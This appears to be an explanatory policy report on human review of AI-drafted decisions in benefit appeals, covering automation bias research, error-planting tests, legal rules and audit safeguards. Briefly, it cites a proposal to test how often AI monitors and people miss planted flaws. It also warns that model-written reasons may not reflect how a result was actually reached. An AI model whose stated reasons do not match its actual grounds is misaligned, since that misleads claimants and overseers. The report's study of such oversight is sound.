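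Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Their leading diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, accuracy on those cases was nearly 30 percentage points lower.

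Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

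Warning people about AI errors may make them more alert. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said they noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who were not. However, the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ detectably, and someone who notices that a system makes mistakes can still accept most of them.

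Automation bias has not appeared in every experiment on government decisions. Before chatbots were common, researchers tested 1,345 civil servants and found no sign of it. But the test came shortly after a scandal over a childcare benefits algorithm, which may have made officials wary. In a more recent and less reassuring study, EU Policy Lab (2025) had human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

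### When the recommendation is right

People also reject good advice. On the hard questions, SNAP caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still answered wrong 35% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, since the caseworkers couldn't know that their chatbot was always correct.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both can rest on the same image. The 2023 version of the paper concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI assistance.

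That conclusion counts against Nevada's design, in which a model drafts the decision and a referee signs it. It may not apply to appeals, because a radiologist sees a prediction, while a referee receives written reasons to check against the file and a hearing they attended. Still, an agency can't assume that a referee working with a model will do better than whichever of them is better alone.

### Trials inside public institutions

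The closest thing to a test in unemployment benefits took place in Colorado. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for adjudicators, the officials who make the first decision on a claim. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggests topics and drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to, but it does not draft the decision.

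Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts. Members of the state's quality assurance team compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which ones the adjudicators had written with the tool.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which is indistinguishable from zero. The quality team had no clear preference between drafts written with and without it. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half thought it saved time.

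The Colorado tool saved time mainly on claims that were already quick. On complex claims, adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing the draft. Nevada expects the reverse, with its largest projected savings coming from appeals that take hours to write up. However, the Colorado tool used a small open model, and a stronger model's drafts might need less editing.

The trial also shows how a comparison with past work can mislead. The quality team preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the state had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and the original ones in 31%. The paper describes this as a significant improvement, but with only 90 comparisons the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.1). The team also preferred the questions written by the control group, adjudicators working without the tool, to the original ones, by 56% to 26%, so an improvement on the original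 questions doesn't by itself show that the tool helped. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew someone was watching.

Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Adjudicators submitted 22% of the model's drafts unchanged and discarded only 1%, and the quality team clearly preferred the edited versions to the originals. But the trial did not include drafts with known errors, so it gives no value for *c*. Missing a poor question is also less serious than missing a false statement in a ruling.

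A much larger experiment has the same gap. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received a legal assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. A district with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

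Appeal rates miss many errors, but the results of the training may still be useful. Judges who received it used the assistant more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. This difference matters because people defer more to a system when its output is hard to verify, according to the medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

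### Review time and workload

Checking a draft takes 10 to 30 minutes, according to estimates Nevada gave The Nevada Independent. The tool can therefore save hours on a long decision, but it saves no time on one that a referee could write in 10 minutes unless the referee skims the draft.

Skimming is tempting because managers would see the time saved in their reports right away, but probably not the extra errors. Reviewing 10,000 drafts would take referees about 3,300 hours at 20 minutes each, or about 830 hours at five minutes each. If 1,000 of those drafts contained errors and the faster review cut the catch rate from 60% to 30%, the agency would save 2,500 hours and issue 300 more wrong decisions. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, a Fordham IPLJ note on the Nevada plan, warns that objections to rulings approved in haste could then add to the backlog.

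Hurried human review can be poor even when no AI is involved, as a Los Angeles court shows. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Court staff must first check that the file meets more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff have an average of four minutes per case, for files averaging 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had not rejected any of the six on those grounds.

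Limiting the number of drafts a referee reviews in a day would address this, but the evidence that it raises the catch rate is indirect. The Los Angeles reviewers missed serious defects when they spent four minutes on each case, and Colorado's adjudicators did better than usual when they had no pressing backlog, but neither comparison isolates the effect of time.

A limit also requires more staff time. The law students who audited the Los Angeles files needed about 14 minutes per file. At that pace, the court's 30,000 requests in a busy year would take roughly 7,000 hours instead of 2,000. An agency that buys a drafting tool because it has too few staff will find it hard to spend the saved hours on review.

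### Deciding before seeing the draft

The review *Man and machine* (2026) lists anchoring, the pull of a figure or answer that someone has already seen, among the biases researchers have found in judges. A referee could avoid some of this pull by recording an outcome and the main findings of fact straight after the hearing, before seeing the software's draft. Nevada's referees are well placed to do this because they hear the evidence themselves.

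Researchers already use this order in experiments. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a set-up in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Any switch between the two answers measures the AI's influence. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that if people see the advice first and then agree with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced them or they would have reached the same answer anyway.

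This order makes influence measurable, but neither experiment tested whether it helps people catch more errors. Some referees might hold on to a wrong first answer when the draft is right, which would raise *w*. Others might write a careless first answer if they know a full draft is coming. An agency could test this by having referees decide before seeing the draft in a random half of appeals and asking independent reviewers to check the decisions in both halves.

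The software could also withhold only the drafts it rates as doubtful, an approach researchers call *selective prediction*. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with every AI prediction, and with potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding those predictions reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. In benefit appeals, referees might similarly overlook more claimants who should win.

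### Links to the record

A draft can link each statement to the page that supports it, which makes checking quicker. The Los Angeles default judgment project built an assistant that works this way. A language model (GPT-4.1) first picks out quotations and tables relevant to a legal requirement. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages.

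Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Those who had the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. The largest gains were on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact. Errors fell by 62% on the requirement concerning the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

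The assistant seems to have improved both *c* and *w*. When the company had asked for more than it was entitled to, assisted students caught the problem in 17 of 18 reviews and unassisted students in 11 of 18. Assisted students also rejected fewer valid files over minor defects. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some where unassisted students had been right. On six of the seven requirements they were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, so their review probably removed slightly more errors than it added.

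These are the most encouraging results for human review, but they do not show that the links were responsible, because the comparison group had no AI. Isolating the effect of the links would require a third group with the same recommendations and no citations. The time limit may also have affected the result, because the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which could make slower reviewers miss defects. Debt files also pose narrower questions than an appeal that depends on which witness to believe.

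Other ways of displaying a model's work have had less effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. In an appeals office, that confidence could lead referees to check less. Explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A link at least takes the referee to evidence the model did not write.

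The links in a draft can't lead the referee to a document the model ignored, and ignoring documents was one of the faults Nevada found in testing. The software could list every document in the file that the draft does not cite, so that the referee can open those first.

### Planting errors on purpose

An agency can measure *c* by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the referees find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for AI companies, which would report the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss. The test should cover the software as well as the referees, because referees can't catch errors in drafts they never see. If the software sends referees 85 of 100 wrong drafts and they catch 60% of those, the whole process catches only 51 errors and the other 49 take effect.

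The planted errors should resemble the ones that drafting tools make, such as a wrong statute, an omitted letter or testimony that nobody gave. Some should favour the claimant and some the agency, in case referees are more forgiving of mistakes that go against the claimant. Even with a good mixture, the test measures only how well referees detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out.

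Nevada could not test its referees by adding old appeals to the queue, because the referees would know they had not heard those cases. It would have to put an error in the draft decision for a live appeal and block the decision until the referee had seen the correct version. The block would have to be automatic, because an error left in by mistake would harm a real claimant.

The number of planted errors determines how precisely the agency can estimate the catch rate. If referees find 60 of 100, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69%. If one referee finds 6 of 10, the range is 31% to 83%, which is too wide to judge that person fairly. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the office as a whole is catching fewer errors.

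### What a low rate of changes means

Agencies can easily track how often referees change a draft. The rate is

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*

and a low value can mean either good drafts or poor checking. Imagine two offices that each handle 10,000 appeals and whose referees never spoil a right draft. In one, 2% of the drafts are wrong and the referees catch 90% of them. In the other, 20% are wrong and the referees catch 9%. Both offices change 180 drafts. The first issues 20 wrong decisions and the second issues 1,820.

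A high rate of changes is just as ambiguous, since referees may be correcting errors, making good drafts worse or only editing the wording. The agency should therefore count changes to the outcome, the findings of fact and the wording separately. If time records show that a referee approves long drafts within a minute and never changes one, someone should review that referee's cases.

The rate of changes becomes much more useful alongside planted errors. Once the agency has estimated *c* from altered drafts and *w* from drafts it knows to be right, it can work out the share of ordinary drafts that are wrong:

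*e* = (*r* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*)

With the values from the start of this section, referees change 7.8% of drafts, and the formula gives 5.8% ÷ 58%, or 10%. The estimate depends on the assumption that referees find real errors as often as planted ones. It also becomes unstable when *c* is close to *w*, because the referees' changes then provide almost no information about which drafts are wrong.

### Blind second review of a sample

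A second official can decide a random sample of appeals again from the hearing recording and the file, without seeing the draft or the original decision. This can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Unemployment agencies already have a basis for this. Magesh and colleagues note that state and federal quality teams audit a random selection of first decisions every quarter. The Nevada Independent reports that two state workers will be involved in each AI-assisted appeal. If the second worker sees the draft and the referee's signature, they may defer to both.

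When two officials disagree, their disagreement does not show which of them is wrong, or that either is. In the Los Angeles audit, three law students reviewed each file independently, and the majority view became the reference answer. For five of the seven requirements, pairs of reviewers disagreed on 3% to 12% of files, even with a detailed checklist. Appeals leave more room for judgment, so an agency would need a third opinion on many disputed cases.

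The sample for human review should include cases that the software has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways for jurisdictions to reach a target for errors in food benefits. In one, people reviewed only the cases that an AI system had flagged. In the other, they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with the AI's flags alone and 25 with both kinds of review. In the combined method, nobody reviewed a flagged case a second time, so any error that the first reviewer failed to correct remained.

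If 580 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and the agency re-examines 500 at random, it should find about 29 of the errors. This would correct few of them, but it would let the agency estimate the true error rate at between roughly 4% and 8%, which is precise enough to tell whether the first review is lowering the error rate from the model's 10%.

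## Must a person decide every appeal, and which other safeguards are proposed?

Few laws require outright that a person decide an administrative appeal, and those that come closest mainly restrict automated refusals. Some critics of automation would likewise let software grant certain claims but never refuse one. This leaves open how much a person must do for a refusal to count as their own decision.

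### What the law requires now

In the United States, the government cannot take away certain benefits without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is required using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a wrong decision, and the burden the safeguard would place on the government. It concluded that a hearing afterwards was enough. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments, with an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons and points to the evidence. In both cases the Court assumed that the decision-maker would be human, so neither case settles whether software could fill that role.

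The *Mathews* test makes error rates legally relevant, so an agency that has never measured its tool's errors will struggle to argue that a further check would add little.

Agencies also have to give reasons. After a formal hearing, a federal agency must explain its conclusions on every material issue, and a court can uphold the decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. States have their own rules. Nevada, for example, requires a referee to make findings of fact.

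Federal agencies have separate rules for AI. The Trump administration repealed the Biden administration's version, according to the nonpartisan National Academy of Social Insurance's report *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025). In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a replacement, memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover state tools such as Nevada's.

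Several states allow only clinicians to deny care on medical grounds. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, although software may assist. The law governs the insurer's own decision, which comes before an outside reviewer sees the case.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise the practice with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The rule can therefore still apply when a person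 signs the final decision.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and those that help judicial authorities apply the law to the facts of a case. The first category would cover a benefits appeal. A patent appeal might fall outside both, depending on whether the board that hears it counts as a judicial authority. A public authority must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

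Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the new date for these two categories is 2 December 2027, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) sets out. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

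Public authorities may have longer. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. The explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems* apply that date only to systems already in service when the duties begin. On this narrower reading, an agency that launched a tool just before December 2027 could have more than two and a half years to comply.

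### When an officer signs

A Canadian court has given human involvement much more weight. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an immigration officer had refused a work permit, doubting that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The officer had used Chinook, a government software tool. The applicant believed it was a form of AI and wanted to know what part it had played. The Federal Court held that Chinook's role was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to judge whether it was fair and reasonable. Falco (2025) quotes the ruling in *Decisions made by AI* and lists arguments that lawyers may still try.

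The court's approach makes some sense, because a court can set aside a refusal if the reasons for it are bad, whatever tool the officer used. But this works only if the reasons show how the officer decided. The court did not examine what the software showed the officer, what it left out, or whether the officer would have reached the same result without it. Falco expects applicants to demand the information fed to the software as part of the record, and to argue that they had a legitimate expectation of human analysis. No Canadian court had tested the second argument when Falco wrote.

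In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada found that an officer's notes gave rise to a reasonable apprehension of bias. The notes called a woman's case a "catastrophe" and complained about Canada's generosity. If a model had turned them into a neutral, well-organised ruling and nobody had kept the originals, the court might have found nothing wrong.

### A person decides every appeal

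The strictest position is that software may help with an appeal but a person must decide it. The National Academy of Social Insurance takes this view of disability claims, arguing that an agency cannot fully automate benefit decisions without putting claimants' rights at risk, and that AI should never make the final decision to refuse a claim. People with disabilities often differ from the typical case in a model's training data, so a system that relies on patterns may be least reliable for the people the programme serves. A person can also notice that the rules fit a case badly, ask another question and be held accountable for the result.

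Another argument for human decision-making is that writing a decision can change the judge's mind. A judge who starts with a snap judgment and a vague memory of a statute may find, while writing, that the reasons do not hold up. Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, explainability, and score-based natural language processing in benefits administration*, warn that a tool that produces good arguments for the judge's first view would remove that opportunity for doubt. If they are right, a person has to do the reasoning, as Canada's veterans board requires, rather than just sign a draft.

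People also make bad decisions. A disability claimant's chances can differ by 46 percentage points depending on the judge, and reviewers often accept wrong recommendations. The Academy itself quotes a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, against assuming that a human overseer will provide adequate control "simply by virtue of being human".

Delay is the other drawback. The Social Security Administration had 523,000 first disability claims pending in 2017 and 1.216 million in July 2024, while the average wait for a first decision rose from 110 to 231 days. The Academy reports similarly long waits for appeals. Pasquale and Malgieri cite figures for about 1.04 million people who applied in 1998, of whom 36% won benefits at first and 59% eventually, so roughly 240,000 won them only after a refusal. They also cite an estimate that thousands of applicants have died while waiting.

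A correct decision comes too late if the person has already been evicted or has died. But the backlog does not by itself justify automation, since an agency could also hire more staff. The Academy attributes Social Security's delays to underfunding, staff turnover and needless complexity, and considers it premature to assume that AI will make staff more productive. Nevada had cleared most of its appeals backlog before its drafting tool was ready.

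### A person reviews every refusal

One compromise is to let software grant clear cases and send every possible refusal to a person. Pasquale and Malgieri defend a version of this for benefits. They argue that automation should never deny a claim that has passed a low threshold of plausibility, but could grant a small share of urgent claims that closely resemble past successful ones. They regard these automated grants as an emergency measure outside the ordinary legal process, justified because that process is too slow for people in desperate need.

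Social Security already takes a milder approach with its Compassionate Allowances software, which searches one field of the application for the names of certain grave illnesses, such as the brain cancer glioblastoma, and allows for spelling mistakes. A match moves the claim to the front of the queue, but staff still decide it.

The case for automatic grants depends on the difference between the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a state immediately grants 100 clear appeals that would otherwise have waited 26 weeks, and five grants are wrong and cost $5,000 each. The 95 people who deserved to win avoid 2,470 weeks without benefits between them. The wrong payments cost $25,000, or about $10 for each week of waiting avoided. Staff also have more time for the other appeals.

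Automatic grants carry several risks. A claimant may meet every medical condition and still be ineligible because they have a job, and the state may later demand the money back. If a system grants claims because they contain certain words, people will learn to use those words. Automatic grants could also favour some groups. Social Security's Quick Disability Determination model, which likewise selects claims for faster handling, mostly selects cancer cases. An outside study found that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among the selected claims, but it could not establish that the model was biased. The Academy recommends using the time saved for people whose files contain little evidence, for instance because they had no health insurance and saw few doctors.

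The tool may also harm people whose claims it does not flag. An examiner who knows that it flags strong claims may read a missing flag as a reason to refuse. The Academy warns of this effect and notes that nobody knows how many refusals it causes. An agency could limit the effect by hiding the tool's result from the people who decide the remaining cases.

The rule also does not account for the harm a favourable decision can do to specific parties, such as an employer opposing an unemployment appeal or competitors whom a patent would restrict.

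### A person reviews the riskiest cases

Another approach is to select cases for review by their estimated risk of error, whichever side the draft favours. Its advocates can argue that reviewing every case leaves too little time to review each one properly. A referee might do more good by spending 20 minutes on each of 500 doubtful drafts than ten minutes on each of 1,000 drafts.

The *Mathews* judgment gives this some support, because the Supreme Court designed its test around the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions. But even if the average error rate is low, people with exceptional cases have the most to fear from such a rule. The software may release a draft that no human has read because the case looks like many others, and the available signals of error all miss some wrong decisions.

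Using the same scores to order the queue is safer. Gartner suggests that regulators could require faster review of insurance denials that a model predicts reviewers will overturn. A wrong score would then delay someone's hearing without taking it away, as long as cases at the back of the queue also have a deadline.

### A person rehears the case on request

The last option is to let the software's decision take effect and give anyone who objects a new hearing before a person. Most people would get an answer within days, and those satisfied with it would not have to wait for a referee. Similarly, where the European data protection rule permits automated decisions based on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention.

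This protects only those who ask. If a share *a* of wrongly refused people request a rehearing and a share *h* of them win, a share

1 − *a* × *h*

of the wrongful refusals remains. Suppose rehearings correct 90% of the wrong refusals that reach them. To do as well as a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in every file, two-thirds of the wrongly refused people would have to ask.

Many would not. They may be ill, may not understand the decision or may trust the computer. In the 2015 fiscal year, Social Security's first reviewers overturned 71.6% of the appealed decisions to stop a disabled worker's benefits after a routine check. This suggests that some of those who accepted the decision lost benefits they should have kept.

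Making it easier to request a rehearing helps some people more than others. After Social Security introduced online disability applications in 2008, appeals rose on average by 2.8% more in counties with good internet access than in mainly rural counties without broadband. An agency could make requests easier by phoning everyone it refuses, or by treating any expression of disagreement as a request. It could also keep paying benefits until the rehearing. The person who rehears the case should decide it afresh, without first reading the software's ruling.

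### The same appeals under each rule

To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose that of 10,000 appeals, 4,000 should succeed and 6,000 should fail. A model gets 10% of each kind wrong, producing 400 wrong refusals and 600 wrong grants. Human reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the drafts they check and introduce none. The riskiest half of the drafts contains 85% of the errors. Under the rehearing rule, half of the people wrongly refused and a fifth of those rightly refused ask for a hearing. Hearings correct 90% of the wrong refusals brought to them.

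| Rule | Cases people handle | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every draft | 10,000 | 160 | 240 |
| Check every draft refusal | 5,800 | 160 | 600 |
| Check the riskiest half | 5,000 | 196 | 294 |
| Rehear on request | 1,280 | 220 | 600 |

Rehearing appeals on request can take more time than checking every draft, because a hearing takes much longer than a check. At three hours each, 1,280 rehearings would take about 3,800 hours, while checking all 10,000 drafts for 20 minutes each would take about 3,300.

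Whether to check every refusal or only the riskiest half of decisions depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant. Checking every refusal prevents 36 more wrongful refusals but allows 306 more wrongful grants, so it is better only if a wrongful refusal is at least 8.5 times as bad. That threshold depends heavily on how well the risk score identifies errors. If the score were useless, the riskiest half would contain only half of the errors, and checking it would leave 280 wrongful refusals and 420 wrongful grants. Checking every refusal would then be better once a wrongful refusal was 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful grant. An agency that has not tested its score cannot know which rule does less harm.

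The example does not cover dignity or consent. Someone who believes the state owes people an answer from a human before refusing them will reject the rehearing rule even if it produces fewer errors. The rules can also be combined, for example by checking every refusal and a random sample of grants.

### Can a model's reasons justify a decision?

Pasquale and Malgieri argue against relying on machine-written opinions to explain decisions. They imagine one system that scores a claim by the words in it and a second, a chatbot trained on past rulings, that writes an opinion to match the score. The opinion might cite suitable precedents and read like an official's work, but it would justify a result that the first system had reached on other grounds. They call this a "simulation of reasoning". A claimant who challenged the opinion would not be challenging the actual grounds for the refusal.

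The law professor Eugene Volokh took the opposing view in a 2019 article, which proposed judging a program's written opinions by their quality. As Pasquale and Malgieri describe his test, courts could legitimately use these opinions if experts could not tell them from those of human judges. A judge in Colombia has already used ChatGPT to write part of a ruling on an autistic child's right to healthcare.

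Officials also write their reasons after deciding. A referee may believe one witness over another within minutes and work out why while writing the decision, and many judges sign opinions that a clerk drafted. US courts generally review an official's stated reasons and refuse to investigate the official's private thoughts. If the legal test is only whether the stated reasons support the result, it seems odd to reject good reasons because a model wrote them.

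This reply weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. A referee who cannot find a respectable reason for a result may change it, whereas a chatbot told to defend a score cannot change the score. The referee can also answer questions about the ruling and will face the same argument in the next case.

Pasquale and Malgieri's description of language models as next-word predictors that cannot apply law to facts is dated, because current models can work through long and difficult problems before answering. Their argument about the two-program design does not depend on that description. The argument is weaker for a single model that works through the evidence before choosing a result, though the model's written steps may still not match the computation that produced the result.

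An agency can test whether the reasons stated in a draft determined its result. If the draft relies on a doctor's letter, for example, the agency could remove the letter from the file and run the appeal again. If the result never changes when the supposedly decisive evidence is removed, the stated reasons did not determine it. Referees would be harder to test this way because they remember the case.

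Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, argues that an authority can satisfy its duty to give reasons with text from a model in some circumstances, but stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively. This seems right if an official has checked the reasons against the file and would defend them, because the claimant and the court then have a real position to challenge. However, checking the reasons does not replace the doubts that the official might have had while writing them.

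Pasquale and Malgieri read the benefits category in the EU's AI Act as covering the system that scores a claim but not a separate model that only explains the score. They call for further rules on such explanations.

### What the builders rule out

The researchers who built the main test systems oppose using them to decide cases. Jang and colleagues released *PILOT-Bench* for research only, forbid its use to automate or replace adjudication, and say that a qualified person needs to review model outputs. For the simulated patent examiners, Jang and colleagues warn against using the results even to pre-judge an application, which would seem to rule out showing them to the examiner in advance.

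Gartner rules out using the health insurance data to fully automate the review of denials or treating a model's forecast as the appropriate outcome. Gartner also worries that a company might turn the models into "semi-automated appeal reviewers" to save money. Having a person involved would not make that acceptable, since the model would still be used for a task it was not trained for.

These warnings limit what an agency can conclude from published scores, although such warnings are common in research and are not evidence that a system is dangerous. An agency or vendor that cites the scores to support an adjudication tool is relying on tests designed for a different use. Cognitive Core, the system that splits an insurance appeal into steps, is an exception because its design allows some decisions to take effect without prior human review.

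### Shadow testing with published error rates

Shadow testing addresses the most basic failure, launching a system that is wrong too often. Because overall accuracy can hide one-sided errors, the agency should publish error rates for each outcome and each group.

The number of cases needed depends on how precise the answer must be. To estimate an error rate near *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an agency needs about

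*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

cases. Suppose an unemployment agency expects its tool to refuse 10% of the claimants who should win, and wants to know the true rate to within three percentage points. Then *n* is 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.0009, or about 385.

Those 385 must all be appeals that should succeed. If 40% of appeals should succeed, the agency has to test about 960 to find that many. To get a separate figure for claimants who need an interpreter, it would need about 960 appeals from that group alone. If the group brings one appeal in ten, a random sample would have to contain about 9,600 appeals, so the agency could test far fewer by deliberately selecting extra cases from the group.

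Someone also has to determine which appeals should succeed, preferably by deciding them again without seeing the original ruling or the draft. At three hours each, 960 appeals would take about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of work for one person.

Gartner's test set gives a less precise error rate for cases with too little information than for overturned denials, because it contains only 175 of the former and 4,393 of the latter. If a model were wrong in 10% of each group, the margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points for the cases with too little information and 0.9 for the overturned denials.

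The test should also compare the tool with alternatives. The repealed Biden-era rules required agencies to show that AI was better suited to a task than other strategies. For a slow appeals office, the natural alternative is to spend the same money on more referees.

### Notice and opt-out

People cannot object to a system they do not know about, so one proposed safeguard is to notify them. Another is an opt-out, which lets someone with an unusual case avoid a tool that may suit it badly. The National Academy of Social Insurance wants Social Security to tell applicants when it uses AI and to describe the tools on its website. Since a web page alone would be easy to miss, the notice of hearing could explain in two or three sentences what the software does, who makes the decision and how to ask for a process without it.

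An opt-out is of little use if it adds six months to the wait. An agency should therefore publish waiting times for both routes and keep enough staff that people who choose the human route are not penalized with long delays. Even then, the people most at risk may be the least likely to opt out, so offering the choice does not justify a high error rate.

A notice should be judged by whether people understand it. By asking about 100 claimants what they think the software will do, the agency could estimate the share who understand to within ten percentage points. It should also record who opts out. If hardly any claimants without a lawyer do, the choice is probably of little practical use to them.

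### Access to the draft and the log

Access to the records can reveal mistakes that are not visible in the finished ruling. A claimant who can see which documents the software read might notice that their doctor's letter is missing. Comparing the draft with the signed decision could show that an invented fact came from the model. The applicant in *Haghshenas* could not get this information.

Judges' drafts are traditionally private because officials need freedom to change their minds, and agencies may object to disclosing a model's draft for the same reason. That reason justifies protecting a referee's own notes, but a model's draft is closer to a report from an outside adviser. Vendors may also claim that details of their software are trade secrets. The Academy warns that such claims can prevent people from understanding or challenging a decision, so an agency should settle the question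 in the contract before buying the system.

Access needs no statistical test because each claimant can check their own file, but the agency has to show that its records are complete. It could pick 300 finished appeals at random and try to reconstruct each decision from the log. If all 300 attempts succeed, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its logs have gaps. A complete log may still be hard to read, so claimants without lawyers would need a short summary.

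### Independent audit

An agency that has bought and promoted a tool has an incentive to believe that it works. An outside audit addresses this conflict of interest. The Academy suggests several arrangements, including an advisory group convened by the National Academies of Sciences and an independent panel that evaluates each system. It also considers an internal ethics officer, who would be quicker to appoint but less independent.

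Auditors should look for missing evidence themselves in a sample of cases, rather than rely only on the files the agency has assembled. Social Security's quality reviews of state disability offices generally find high accuracy, but they use only the evidence that the office chose to collect, so they would miss a hospital record that the office had failed to request. An audit of software would miss it too if the auditors used only the same file.

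An audit comparing groups needs about 680 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. Auditors also need to know which group each claimant belongs to, and the Academy reports that Social Security has not collected data on race and ethnicity for decades. They could start with characteristics already in the file, such as age, language, type of illness and whether the claimant had a representative.

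### Power to stop the system

A system that passes its tests can get worse after the law changes or the model is updated, and the Academy warns that the staff checking it may become less alert over time. Managers under pressure to clear a backlog will be reluctant to admit that the tool is failing, so someone must have the authority to suspend it and a rule for when to do so.

Suppose the tool normally gets 5% of decisions wrong, and independent reviewers check 100 random decisions each week. The agency could suspend the tool whenever the reviewers find ten or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 5%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the rule would have about a 55% chance of stopping the tool in the first week and a 96% chance of stopping it within four. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner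 but cause more false alarms.

After stopping the tool, the agency should reopen decisions made since the tool last passed a check, without waiting for the people affected to appeal. The agency also needs referees who can still hear and write up cases without it. If it has cut those jobs to pay for the software, suspending the tool would halt appeals, and officials would have a strong reason to leave it running.
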